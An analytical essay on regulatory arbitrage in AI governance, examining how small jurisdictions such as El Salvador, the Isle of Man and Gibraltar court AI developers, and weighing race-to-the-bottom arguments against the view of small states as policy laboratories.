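# Regulatory Arbitrage and Small Jurisdictions That Court AI Developers

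## What small jurisdictions offer AI developers

Regulatory arbitrage means placing a company, or one of its activities, under a jurisdiction's law to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Companies did this with corporate charters, gambling licences and crypto registrations long before artificial intelligence became another reason to do it. A small jurisdiction here means a country, territory or sub-national state whose home market is small compared with the business it hopes to attract. Several now court AI developers, and El Salvador and the Isle of Man have passed laws to attract them.

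Some people expect competition between jurisdictions for AI developers to lower safety standards, and others expect it to produce experiments that everyone can learn from. Sceptics of both views think it hardly matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because those companies are tied to large states.

Suppose a firm makes a chatbot that diagnoses skin complaints. Its headquarters and engineers are in Canada, it holds its licence from a small island, and nearly all its paying users live in Germany. Canada is the firm's home state, where it has most of its staff and its main legal ties. The island is its host state. Host states license firms, or house their tests or computers, in return for fees, tax, jobs or prestige. Germany is a market state, where the firm's customers or the people affected by its product live. The firm is engaging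 in regulatory arbitrage if it chose the island because the island doesn't require a clinical trial, but mostly not if it chose the island because officials there ask the same questions as Canada's and answer letters within a week.

The licence binds the island's officials, but not Germany's unless Germany has agreed to honour it. A German patient whose melanoma the chatbot missed can usually still rely on German law.

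### What a developer can move

A developer can separately move its legal seat, its computers and training runs, its tests, or its product launches. Which rules it escapes depends on the grounds other states use to apply them. El Salvador's Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial states its grounds unusually plainly in its *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025). The rules apply if the firm has a registered domicile or permanent establishment in the country; if someone trains, tunes, evaluates or runs the system on machines there; or if the system deliberately targets El Salvador and makes decisions that affect its residents. Online access from El Salvador is not enough by itself. Many states use some mixture of the same grounds, so a developer that moves only one part of its business tends to remove one ground for regulation and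 leave the others.

The legal seat is the cheapest to move, since a filing and a local agent are often enough. Moving it changes the company law that applies to the firm, often its tax, and any AI duties that depend on where the firm is established. Duties that depend on where its staff, machines or customers are do not change. A new seat can also add duties. A developer that moves its seat to Ireland, a small state, comes under European Union law. In July 2026 Ireland's president signed an act that provides for national supervision and enforcement of the EU AI Act, as Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) explains. The act creates an independent AI Office, which already has a chief executive, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026).

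A developer that trains its models in data centers abroad can avoid its home state's planning and energy rules, along with any duties that apply only to training on home soil. The home state can still regulate the company itself and control exports of chips or of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Sales are subject to the rules of the market where they take place, so German and EU rules apply if the developer sells the model in Germany, wherever it was trained.

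Developers run some tests on people, such as trials of a diagnostic tool in a clinic or a driverless car on a public road, and others on systems, such as checking whether a model can break into a computer network. Moving a test to a small jurisdiction lets a developer avoid the permission and consent rules of the place it left. However, other jurisdictions may not accept the results. A German regulator, for example, can refuse clinical data that it thinks the firm gathered too loosely. The host's permission also does not cover damage outside its borders, which is a greater concern for a model with an internet connection than for a car on an island.

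Moving a product launch to a lenient jurisdiction achieves the least. Users there get the product sooner, and the firm may learn something from them. But the firm avoids a strict market's rules only while it keeps the product out of that market.

### Five kinds of offer

Small jurisdictions offer AI developers five kinds of benefit: lighter duties, legal certainty, speed, money, and access to test subjects. Only lighter duties are plainly a lower standard, because the firm owes less to other people than it would elsewhere. Legal certainty means the firm knows what the rules are and what it owns, though the rules may be just as strict. Speed means a shorter wait for the same decision. Money covers grants, tax breaks and public contracts. Access to test subjects means a firm can try its product on patients, pupils, roads or public records.

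The last four offers can hide a lower standard, though they aren't lower standards in themselves. A permit may come quickly because the office is well run or because nobody reads the application. Whether access to patients is unfair to them depends on what they consented to and who pays if the test injures them. An offer therefore has to be judged mainly by its text, not its label.

### El Salvador's AI law

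The Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador's *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025) dates from 26 February 2025 and came from President Nayib Bukele's government. It created the agency, known by its Spanish initials ANIA, and a national registry of AI development. Firms that register get a set of protections, of which these four bear most on liability:

| What a registered firm is protected from | Condition attached |
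|---|---|
| Court orders that limit its use of openly accessible data for research or machine learning | The use respects intellectual property, privacy and other law |
| Liability for research, experiments and sandbox tests, including errors and unintended results | No commercial deployment, and no direct interference with users' rights |
| Liability for misuse of its tools by third parties | The firm shows reasonable efforts to meet standards of safety, ethics and operation |
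| Liability for the use of exported technology outside El Salvador | The firm complies with Salvadoran export law and relevant international agreements |

A firm must also follow any technical rules that apply to it. If it uses AI commercially, or to decide who gets a right or a service, it must tell users when an AI made or drove the decision, explain the decision, and let them contest it before a human.

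The protections are not equally generous. The one on misuse is modest, because in many legal systems a toolmaker who took reasonable care would already have a good defence against a claim over a stranger's misuse. The research protection goes further, because the statute attaches no duty of care to it. *El Salvador Is the First Latin American Country to Regulate AI* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) describes the safeguards in general as contingent on reasonable efforts, but the statute applies that condition only to third-party misuse. The export protection looks the most like a classic arbitrage offer, since the people who would bear the loss live abroad and had no say in the law. It is also probably the weakest in practice, because a Salvadoran statute governs Salvadoran courts, and someone harmed by an exported system in Germany would most likely sue there.

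The statute gave the agency ninety days to issue rules on the registry. That period ended in June 2025, and the rules appeared in the official gazette on 25 August, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología*. Most firms can choose whether to register, and those that do receive the protections. Registration is compulsory for firms that use AI as the controlling factor in consequential decisions in six fields: health, credit and insurance, biometric identification in public places, public services, employment, and education and professional licensing.

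For a frontier developer, the exclusions matter more than the liability protections. A company does not have to register just because it supplies general-purpose models, programming interfaces or cloud services to others. A system still in training does not have to be registered either, even if it is trained on sensitive data, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about individuals. A frontier training run in El Salvador would therefore fall within the agency's jurisdiction but require only reasonable efforts at responsible design, some documentation, and guidance for whoever uses the system.

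The agency also sets a lower standard for registered firms by limiting its own powers. It may ask them for high-level descriptions, statistical summaries, performance figures and declarations of compliance. It may not demand source code, model architecture, weights or raw training data, or order an outside audit of them. When a firm breaks the rules, officials first offer advice and at least sixty days to fix the problem, then issue a formal notice and an order to comply. Only serious and repeated violations go to other authorities. ANIA can act at once against a clear and imminent danger, but officials would probably struggle to recognise one in a model they cannot examine.

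Other parts of the rules offer certainty or speed. A firm certified under a recognised international standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management systems, is presumed to comply. The agency is the single point of contact. The statute bars licence terms on models and weights that limit innovation, competition or research, which might have deterred commercial developers, but the agency confirms that proprietary licences are fully valid. A foreign firm can register by naming a representative, without forming a local company. A developer could therefore gain the Salvadoran protections without moving anything there, although they would matter only to the extent that it is exposed to Salvadoran courts.

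The legislature amended the law once, in July 2025, without changing the liability protections. The amendment made ANIA an autonomous public body with its own assets and budget, allowed it to charge for services and take donations and loans, and added robotics to its remit.

The agency's record since then is less impressive than its powers on paper. Its first director, Mario José Flamenco Rivas, took office in June 2025 and resigned on 1 July 2026 to work on energy and infrastructure (Periódico Equilibrium, *Renuncia el director de la Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026). The statutory term is five years. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists ANIA as operational but without a website as of August 2026. The government seems to have shifted its focus towards speed and money. In September 2026 the legislature approved special rules for national AI and robotics projects (Alegria,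 *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*, 2026). Officials can award contracts for these projects directly under certain conditions. Data centres can qualify, the rules cover the hiring of foreign specialists, and ANIA decides which projects count.

### The Isle of Man

The Isle of Man is a self-governing Crown Dependency in the Irish Sea with a long record of attracting finance and online gambling firms. In September 2025 its chief minister, Alfred Cannan, announced a National Office for AI Development and Regulation, to open before the end of the year. Horton (2025), in *Isle of Man stakes its claim on AI governance*, quotes Cannan on finding out where regulation or legislation "can give us competitive advantage". That advantage could come from weaker rules than the EU's or from better ones. The island's information commissioner took it to mean better rules, and spoke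 of a chance to set the standard for AI regulation.

Neither has happened so far. The government delayed the office's opening to January 2026. It also postponed its national AI strategy because, as enterprise minister Tim Johnston told Tynwald, a strategy would lack ownership without an office to carry it out (manx.news, *National Office for AI to Start in New Year*). The office opened as the "National AI Office", without "Development and Regulation" in its name. For its first year it has £1 million and six tasks, which Channel Eye's *National AI Office launched to help seize opportunity* (2026) lists: a national strategy, AI literacy, adoption by businesses, guidance on safe use, better public services and workforce training. None of these involves licensing or making binding rules, so the office has nothing for a developer seeking lighter duties to apply for.

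The Isle of Man's legal novelty is a law that lets a foundation, a legal entity that holds assets for stated purposes, hold a dataset as registered property. *Data Asset Foundation Regime* (Strandskov, 2026), a government consultation paper, describes two stages of registration. Provisional registration gives the dataset an identifier but no property right. The foundation acquires the right only at full registration, after an independent, accredited assessor has checked the dataset against its declared attributes. The right covers that particular curated and documented version of the data, and others remain free to use the information in it.

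Registration offers legal certainty. A company that wants to license data for AI training could show a buyer who controls the data and on what terms, and might be able to borrow against it. Registration does not override data protection law, intellectual property law or the rules of a regulated sector, so registering a collection of pirated books would not make it lawful. Strandskov also acknowledges that courts elsewhere will decide for themselves whether to recognise a Manx right.

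The law has passed but was not yet operational by mid-2026. *Isle of Man launches first data asset law framework* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in May that the law had received Royal Assent, while work continued on the register and secondary regulations. By July, a local law practice and a local trust company had started a website to explain the "emerging" regime to clients, with AI training among the suggested uses, according to iomtoday.co.im's *Isle of Man firms launch 'Data Asset Foundation Knowledge Hub' for organisations* (2026).

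### Sandboxes and exemptions

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules waived. The firm reports what it learns, and at the end it either meets the ordinary rules or stops. A permanent exemption, by contrast, requires no supervision and never restores the waived rule.

El Salvador offers both a sandbox and an exclusion for suppliers of general-purpose models. Under the rules of the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, a sandbox lasts twelve months and can be renewed once if the firm is still innovating and has kept to the conditions. The firm gets twelve months without sanctions, continuous feedback from officials, a fast route to certification, and protection from liability if it acts in good faith and takes reasonable steps to reduce risk. To enter, it must submit a letter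 of intent and a basic plan for mitigating risks, and promise to share its lessons with the agency. When it leaves, it must take one of the standard routes to compliance or cease any operation that requires registration. Time in the sandbox also counts as compliance for a further year if the system has not materially changed, so on a plain reading a firm could go three years before it has to certify anything. The exclusion is a much larger concession for frontier AI, because it has no end date, no supervision and no requirement to share lessons.

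The Salvadoran statute defines a "sandbox" as an isolated virtual environment in which engineers can run tests without touching live systems, but the agency's rules use the word for the supervised programme, which may well involve real people. The statute protects sandbox activities without attaching a duty of care. That is fairly harmless if the protection covers only virtual environments, and considerably less so if it covers the supervised programme. This protection is also the closest El Salvador comes to offering test subjects. The listed admission requirements don't limit how many people a test may affect, though the agency can attach conditions, and the statute includes informed consent among its general principles.

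### What the hosts gain, and who has come

El Salvador has broad hopes, despite its weak starting position. *El Salvador entre los países con menor preparación de la IA* (2026) reports that a UN regional commission ranks the country among those least prepared for AI. In a July 2026 speech in Geneva, Vice-President Félix Ulloa presented AI governance as a practical way to innovate and attract opportunities, according to the Presidencia de la República de El Salvador's *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026). The agency can also earn money directly, since its director sets the prices for its services. The Manx aim is narrower. Strandskov writes of attracting data-intensive companies and financial instruments backed by data, which would bring work to the lawyers, trustees and assessors whom the regime requires.

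No frontier developer is publicly known to have taken up an offer of lighter rules from either place. The AI company that showed interest in El Salvador in July 2026, Teknomic, is not a frontier developer. Diario La Página's *Teknomic presenta propuesta de gobernanza digital basada en inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that it brought Ulloa a proposal for AI-based digital governance, but making a proposal to a government is not the same as relocating. The registry could hold names that outsiders have not seen, since the agency has no website and is hard to check. Still, a government courting AI firms would want to announce a leading laboratory's arrival.

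One likely reason that no frontier developer has taken up these offers is that developers have faced few binding rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that twelve companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks during 2025, that most risk management remained voluntary, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of these practices into legal requirements. A company gains nothing by moving abroad to avoid a voluntary commitment that it can revise at home. Ireland's enforcement act came five months later, and as more such duties take effect, lenient jurisdictions will have more to offer. The absence of frontier developers so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under stricter rules.

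## The case that competition pulls safety standards down

The worry about places like El Salvador rests on incentives, so it applies even if no leading laboratory has moved there yet. A host state gains fees, jobs and publicity from the firms it licenses, while most of the people those firms could harm live elsewhere. Economists call such a harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction or the decision to permit it. The host has little reason to take that cost into account. Other hosts see firms choosing the lenient jurisdiction and match its terms. Larger states, which would have kept their rules if nobody had undercut them, then soften those rules to keep the industry at home. In this race to the bottom, each state responds sensibly to what the others are doing, but they all end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

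Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may carry on in a country with fewer restrictions. Avoiding safety rules then becomes a competitive advantage. Marwala names no developer that has done this. American lawyers have argued for decades over whether competition for corporate charters pulled standards down in the same way.

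Economists have explained in some detail why a small state would be the first to lower its standards. A large state's reasons for following are more political, and the evidence about them is harder to interpret.

### Why small places cut first

The standard explanation comes from research on tax. *Jeux Sans Frontieres* (Kanbur and Keen, 1993) models two countries of unequal size that compete for shoppers near their border. A shopper buys abroad if the tax saved is more than the cost of the trip, and each government picks the rate that raises the most revenue, given the other's rate. The smaller country ends up with the lower rate.

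An invented example shows the reason, with AI firms in place of shoppers and a licence fee in place of the tax. A large state has 100 firms and a small state has 2, and both charge 10 at first. Either can cut its fee to 8. If only the large state cuts, it attracts both of the small state's firms. If only the small state cuts, 30 firms move to it. If both charge the same fee, every firm stays where it is.

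| Fees | Large state collects | Small state collects |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 10 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Only the large state cuts to 8 | 102 × 8 = 816 | 0 |
| Only the small state cuts to 8 | 70 × 10 = 700 | 32 × 8 = 256 |
| Both charge 8 | 100 × 8 = 800 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

A fee cut also applies to the firms that already pay. The large state would need 25 new firms to break even at the lower fee, and only 2 are available. The small state gives up almost nothing and comes out ahead after attracting one firm, since three firms at 8 bring in 24. So the large state would never cut first, but the small state would. The large state then collects more by matching the cut (800) than by keeping its fee (700). Once it matches, both states collect less than they did at the start, and the small state has a reason to cut again.

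In the full model the cutting stops short of zero, because moving costs something. Agrawal, Bagh and Mardan (2025), in *Sensitivity versus size*, set out the condition that each government's best rate satisfies:

T = B / s

Here T is the tax, B is the number of buyers the state ends up with, and s is the number it loses for each unit it adds to the tax. With only two states, s is the same for both, because every buyer who leaves one state goes to the other. The ratio of the two tax rates therefore equals the ratio of the two states' buyers, so the state with fewer buyers charges less.

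Kanbur and Keen found that a difference in size between two countries makes this competition more wasteful and harms both. They also found that the small country loses if both adopt a common tax rate anywhere between the two that competition produces, because it is no longer cheaper. But both countries gain from a minimum rate in that range. The minimum forces the small country to raise its rate, the large country can then raise its own, and the small country still undercuts it. If safety rules worked the same way, a small host would resist a uniform standard but might accept a minimum one. Kanbur and Keen also allowed that the best response to freer cross-border trade may be to do nothing.

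The prediction that small places undercut larger ones can also fail once three or more jurisdictions compete, as Agrawal and colleagues show. Massachusetts is larger than Connecticut or Rhode Island, but many people live close to its borders with both, so it can gain more shoppers from a tax cut than either of them. Among neighbouring American counties, the one with the highest tax rate was also the most populous in only 16% of cases. For firms, the gain depends on the spread of their moving costs instead of the population near the border. A state gains from leniency only if many firms are nearly indifferent about moving there, which may be true of small start-ups but is much more doubtful for frontier developers.

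Another advantage of small states is that they can change their laws quickly. *Asymmetric Competition among Nation States*, by Han, Pieretti and colleagues, includes this flexibility in its model, along with a weakness that usually accompanies it, a limited capacity to provide public services. An AI host with both traits could write a licensing law in months but would lack the staff to check what its licensees do.

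### Where a safety standard differs from a tax

Relaxing a safety standard, unlike cutting a tax, gives up no revenue, and a government bears the added harm only to the extent that it falls on its own people. Suppose that lax rules add an expected harm of 20 for each of the small state's 32 firms, or 640 in total, and that 1% of this harm falls on the state's residents. The state would bear 6.4 and collect 256. A large state that housed the same firms and a quarter of the people they affect would bear 160. A small state therefore has even more reason to undercut on safety than on tax, because it bears little of the harm in addition to having little revenue to lose.

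A tax cut mostly moves money from a treasury to firms, and the next government can reverse it, but lax testing of a dangerous model may cause losses that no later rule can undo. Those losses may also be far larger than any fee the jurisdiction collects. Safety standards are harder to compare than published tax rates, because a regulator can lower them by leaving files unopened, without changing the law.

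Two other differences weaken the comparison. Firms sometimes want a strict regulator because its approval reassures customers and insurers, but hardly any firm pays extra tax to look trustworthy. And the tax in Kanbur and Keen's model depends on where the shopper buys, so shoppers can escape it by crossing the border. Many safety rules apply wherever the product is used, so the tax model fits the training, internal use and testing of AI systems much better than it fits their sale.

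### How companies play states against each other

The tax model covers only how firms respond to prices, but real companies also lobby, delay and threaten. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold try to capture this behavior by describing AI regulation as a game played within and between countries.

A country's government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. The government can tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company that finds compliance too costly can withdraw from the market, leaving the country without its products.

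Countries compete for AI investment, and the journal article *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes four ways this could settle. Countries could keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage. They could harmonise their rules. One large market's strict rule could become the world's default because a single version of a product is cheaper to make, as when Apple moved to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Or countries could insist on separate regimes and separate products. Lancieri and two colleagues see the underlying choice as one between the risks of arbitrage and the risks of fragmentation. They expect mostly fragmentation, with cooperation inside clubs of like-minded states. They most fear that companies will bring about harmonisation by persuading governments everywhere to adopt the light rules the industry wants.

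Lancieri and colleagues use Ireland as their example of a small state giving way. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish data protection authority their lead regulator under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Lancieri and colleagues claim that the companies captured this regulator and so prevented enforcement. If they are right, Ireland is an almost perfect example of the mechanism, because it gets the jobs and the tax while people in other member states get weak protection from an authority that doesn't answer to them. But they assert the capture in a single sentence, without evidence, and "prevented" is too strong, since the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. It did so after the EU's joint board of regulators had told it to impose a fine, so reluctance is probably a fairer description than capture.

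Lancieri and colleagues also give an example from a large state. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, which they read as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States. If the largest home state offers lenient rules, a developer that wants them doesn't need to move to a small jurisdiction, and the competition to lower standards would start with the largest state.

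### Threats that work without a move

Regulatory chill is a government's decision not to adopt a rule because it fears that firms will leave or withhold products. This can happen even if no firm moves, and the government doesn't have to think that any probably will. If it values a testing rule at 10 and continued access to frontier models at 200, a 5% chance of losing access cancels the rule's benefit.

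Withholding a product is a more believable threat than moving a company, because it is cheap and reversible. Lancieri and colleagues note that Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Threats to leave have a weaker record. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if its rules proved too heavy. The EU passed its AI Act anyway, and OpenAI stayed.

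In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs listed the "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states" among China's advantages (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI reasoned that state AI laws burden only American companies because they are harder to enforce against Chinese ones. It counted 781 state AI bills that year. It asked for a voluntary federal partnership whose members would get liability protection and an exemption from state rules on frontier model security.

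This uses the word "arbitrage" loosely, since no company relocates in the story. The claim is that a rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage against rivals it doesn't cover. That can be true, but it would count against almost any national safety rule, however good, as long as some rival escaped it.

OpenAI's position has since shifted considerably. In July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar frontier safety laws, while still warning against a patchwork. New York had followed California's disclosure framework, and Illinois had strengthened it by adding independent verification. In September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four more California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously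 declined to back. Lehane gave the recent jump in AI capabilities as the reason, and also wrote that standards must eventually reach beyond national borders and that a federal framework should not drive innovation overseas.

If a government had dropped a testing rule in early 2025 to please OpenAI, it would have given up something the company was asking for eighteen months later. A developer's claim that a rule is unbearable is therefore a poor guide to whether the rule would make it leave.

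The clearest recent statement of the fear behind regulatory chill comes from Britain. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that the law should not require independent testing of frontier models before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, quotes him as saying the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models". According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he also argued that a British law would do little to restrain frontier development, because the United States and China dominate it, and that Britain might lose the tools it needs to manage the risks. Officials have a narrower worry, according to Guardian reporting cited by Constantin, that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute, the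 government's testing body, to lose its early access to American models.

The institute has that access only because companies choose to grant it. A few weeks earlier, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had drawn the opposite conclusion from this dependence. It warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, and lists the lack of a legal power to demand it among ten gaps in British law. The committee accepts that the firms behind most of the leading models are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, but its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for developers to open their models to independent researchers before release, as aviation and drug companies submit to safety assessment.

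Reynolds was worried about losing products, and lenient small jurisdictions are not part of his argument. His statement is good evidence that ministers in a country with a fairly large market take the risk seriously, but it does not support the idea that places like El Salvador are the reason.

### Whether softening the rules pays

Abiri disputes this line of thought, arguing that states exaggerate the threat and that deregulation defeats its own purpose. Abiri calls the mistake the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by dropping AI oversight to win a technological race. Abiri accepts national security as the aim and asks whether deregulation achieves it.

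Abiri doubts that weaker oversight would bring a country the three benefits needed to justify it: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater safety. Abiri finds that leads in AI don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems, for example, shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. On innovation, Abiri argues that clear rules often help firms by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research on this question concerns environmental law, where a 2017 review that Abiri cites found that regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. Abiri also expects weaker oversight to make countries less safe, first by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then by spreading the means to build biological weapons, and in the long run by encouraging states to deploy systems they cannot control. These dangers cross borders, so each country that weakens its oversight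 leaves all countries more vulnerable.

The evidence on competitiveness is the most useful for judging whether firms leave, but it is suggestive at best, because a rule on factory emissions and a duty to delay a model's release burden firms in quite different ways. Short leads also limit what a country achieves by slowing down on its own, since if rivals catch up within months, it keeps dangerous capabilities out of the world only briefly.

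Abiri's argument also combines two accounts of deregulation that are in tension. In the first, deregulation fails even the country that does it, so governments are making a mistake that better evidence should correct. In the second, it helps each country a little but harms all of them together, so governments face a trap like the one in the fee table, and only an agreement gets them out. The article's title suggests the trap, but much of the text describes the mistake. The reply is strongest against large states that loosen their rules in the hope of security. It barely applies to a small host, which wants fees and jobs, has no technological lead to protect, and may well profit from leniency as Kanbur and Keen's model predicts.

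### Telling chill from preference

A government that declines to regulate may fear losing firms or products, or it may not want the rule. Ministers who dislike a rule have good reason to blame foreign companies for its absence, so their explanations are weak evidence of the government's motive.

Both readings fit the British case. Reynolds gave loss of access as a reason, and officials apparently share that fear in private. But EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that he also defended Britain's existing system, in which each regulator oversees AI in its own sector. The government had also lost enthusiasm for an AI bill well before he spoke. A year earlier, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be none, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025).

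Australia looks more like regulatory chill at first sight, because its government proposed mandatory guardrails for organisations across the AI supply chain in 2024 and dropped them in December 2025. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails* calls the reversal a "major backflip". MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) reports that ministers chose to rely on existing law. They also wanted to build up a local AI industry. Fear of losing investment could explain the change, but so could lobbying or a sincere belief that existing law was enough.

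Internal government papers would be the best evidence of chill. They might show that officials recommended a testing duty on its merits and ministers removed it after meeting a developer or seeing a forecast of lost investment. Another sign would be a government regulating those who cannot leave and sparing those who can. A British hospital that uses AI is not going to move abroad, but an American developer can withhold a release from Britain. If ministers imposed strict duties on hospitals and none on developers, even though developers were better placed to prevent the harm, fear of exit would be a likely explanation. If they regulated neither, a preference for light rules would be more likely.

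The strongest evidence would come from a government that no longer fears losing developers but has yet to decide whether to require testing. Britain may provide it in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency and will seek common safeguards, including independent verification, under a proposed Manchester Compact. If the United States and China agreed to require testing before release, developers could no longer escape the requirement by avoiding Britain. If Britain passed a testing law soon afterwards, that would suggest ministers had held back for fear of losing developers. Continued refusal would suggest that they had never wanted such a law.

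## The case that small jurisdictions are useful laboratories

For much of AI, governments don't know even roughly which rules they would choose if nobody could undercut them, though the argument about a race to the bottom depends on the assumption that they do. A small state that tries something unusual may therefore help other governments, because they can watch what happens without taking the risk themselves.

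The image of the state as a laboratory comes from a dissent by Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court. In 1925 Oklahoma declared ice-making a public business. Anyone who wanted to make or sell ice needed a licence, and a state commission could refuse one if existing plants met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which held a licence, sued a competitor named Liebmann, who had none. The Court sided with Liebmann. Brandeis disagreed, writing that one brave state can act as a laboratory for new policies "if its citizens choose" and "without risk to the rest of the country" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories*, 1932).

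Brandeis therefore assumed that the people who bear the risk of an experiment have chosen it, and that a failure harms only the state that tried it. Both assumptions fit the ice trade unusually well. Brandeis's footnotes explain that the trade was local because ice melted in transit and was expensive to ship relative to its value. If the law had raised the price of ice, Oklahomans would have paid it, and they could have voted out the legislators responsible. Other states were already reacting. Arkansas had passed a similar law, and legislators in five more states had introduced bills.

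Oklahoma's experiment was also a restriction. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)* notes that Brandeis wanted governments to play a larger part in regulating business. His dissent supports letting states differ, but it does not favor lenient rules over strict ones.

### Choosing a government by moving

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, made an economic version of the argument. People have a reason to understate how much they value a public service, since they hope to enjoy it while others pay. Tiebout argued that they reveal their preferences when they choose where to live. If lifeguards' wages rise, taxes rise in towns with beaches, and residents who hardly use the beach may move to a town without one. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each resident comes to getting what they want.

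The model depends on seven assumptions. People can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so jobs don't restrict where they live. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below it try to attract residents. No town's services help or harm its neighbours.

*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) reports that later writers drew the stronger conclusion that competition drives out wasteful or self-serving local governments much as it drives out inefficient firms. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens, regards Tiebout's article as arguably the main intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition. The legal scholar Roberta Romano defended competition for corporate charters on related grounds.

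The assumption that residents know how jurisdictions differ matters less than it seems to. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that an informed minority who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. AI companies are probably better informed than households, because they can pay lawyers to compare jurisdictions.

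The assumption that one town's services don't affect its neighbours is much harder to drop. Tiebout gave the example of a town that gains when a neighbouring town sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers when that neighbour polices badly. Tiebout accepted that towns might need some form of integration if such effects are large enough.

The model is also difficult to apply to AI because Tiebout's movers live with the results of their choice. A town with bad policing loses the residents who suffer from it. But when an island licenses a chatbot for use in Germany, the firm moves and German users live with the results. The firm can leave if it is dissatisfied, but the users cannot, because they were never on the island. Competition therefore rewards the jurisdiction that best satisfies firms.

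### Gibraltar's pitch

Small regulators have a more practical argument that doesn't depend on Tiebout. Gibraltar, a British territory on Spain's southern coast, often makes it. One of the fullest statements is *Gibraltar and AI*, an undated article by the local law firm Hassans, written the week a health version of ChatGPT launched.

Hassans argues that many of an AI company's largest risks lie outside the technology, in data protection, liability and cross-border exposure. Firms tend to discover these problems only after building a product around the wrong assumptions. In Gibraltar, regulators, advisers and founders meet often and directly, so they can raise such problems at the design stage and reject or improve proposals before anyone depends on them. Hassans also claims that Gibraltar has relevant experience, having taken on online gambling, and later distributed ledgers (the shared databases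 behind cryptocurrencies), when other places avoided them or missed the opportunity. Gibraltar then adapted its rules to fit, with oversight that Hassans calls "right-touch".

Gibraltar still works this way. In July 2026 it published regulations for prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. *Gibraltar unveils dedicated prediction markets regulation* (Macedo, 2026) reports that the territory had already granted two licences and that no other gambling licensing centre had separate rules for these markets. *Gibraltar Pitches Itself as Europe's Prediction Markets Home* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that by November Gibraltar's justice minister was promoting the territory to the industry while regulators elsewhere in Europe kept blocking the platforms.

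A jurisdiction that accepts business others refuse can still regulate it strictly. In a draft dated 19 November, Gibraltar's gambling commissioner proposed rules that would hold operators responsible for an AI system's decisions even if they bought the system from someone else. Operators would also have to name an accountable person, allow humans to override decisions that affect customers, and disclose AI-made content (Bjoerck (2026), *Gibraltar draft rules would make operators answer for AI decisions*). A regulator with no experience of supervising gambling firms would probably have taken longer to write such specific rules. Gibraltar has not always moved quickly, though. The chief minister said in December 2023 that the government intended to regulate AI, and Pott and Killick (2025) were still making the case for doing so in June 2025, in *The Future of AI in Gibraltar and the Need to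 Regulate*.

Hassans has a commercial interest here because companies that set up in Gibraltar need lawyers. It was also a founding sponsor, with a bank and a telecoms company, of an invitation-only AI conference for officials, regulators and executives, according to the Government of Gibraltar's *Gibraltar Advances Responsible AI Leadership Following AI Futures & Foresight Conference* (2026). Its argument may still be right, but the firm cites the growth of the gambling and ledger industries as evidence that their regimes worked, and gives no figures on how customers fared. The conference also illustrates a weakness of short lines of communication, since they connect officials to firms much more closely than to users abroad.

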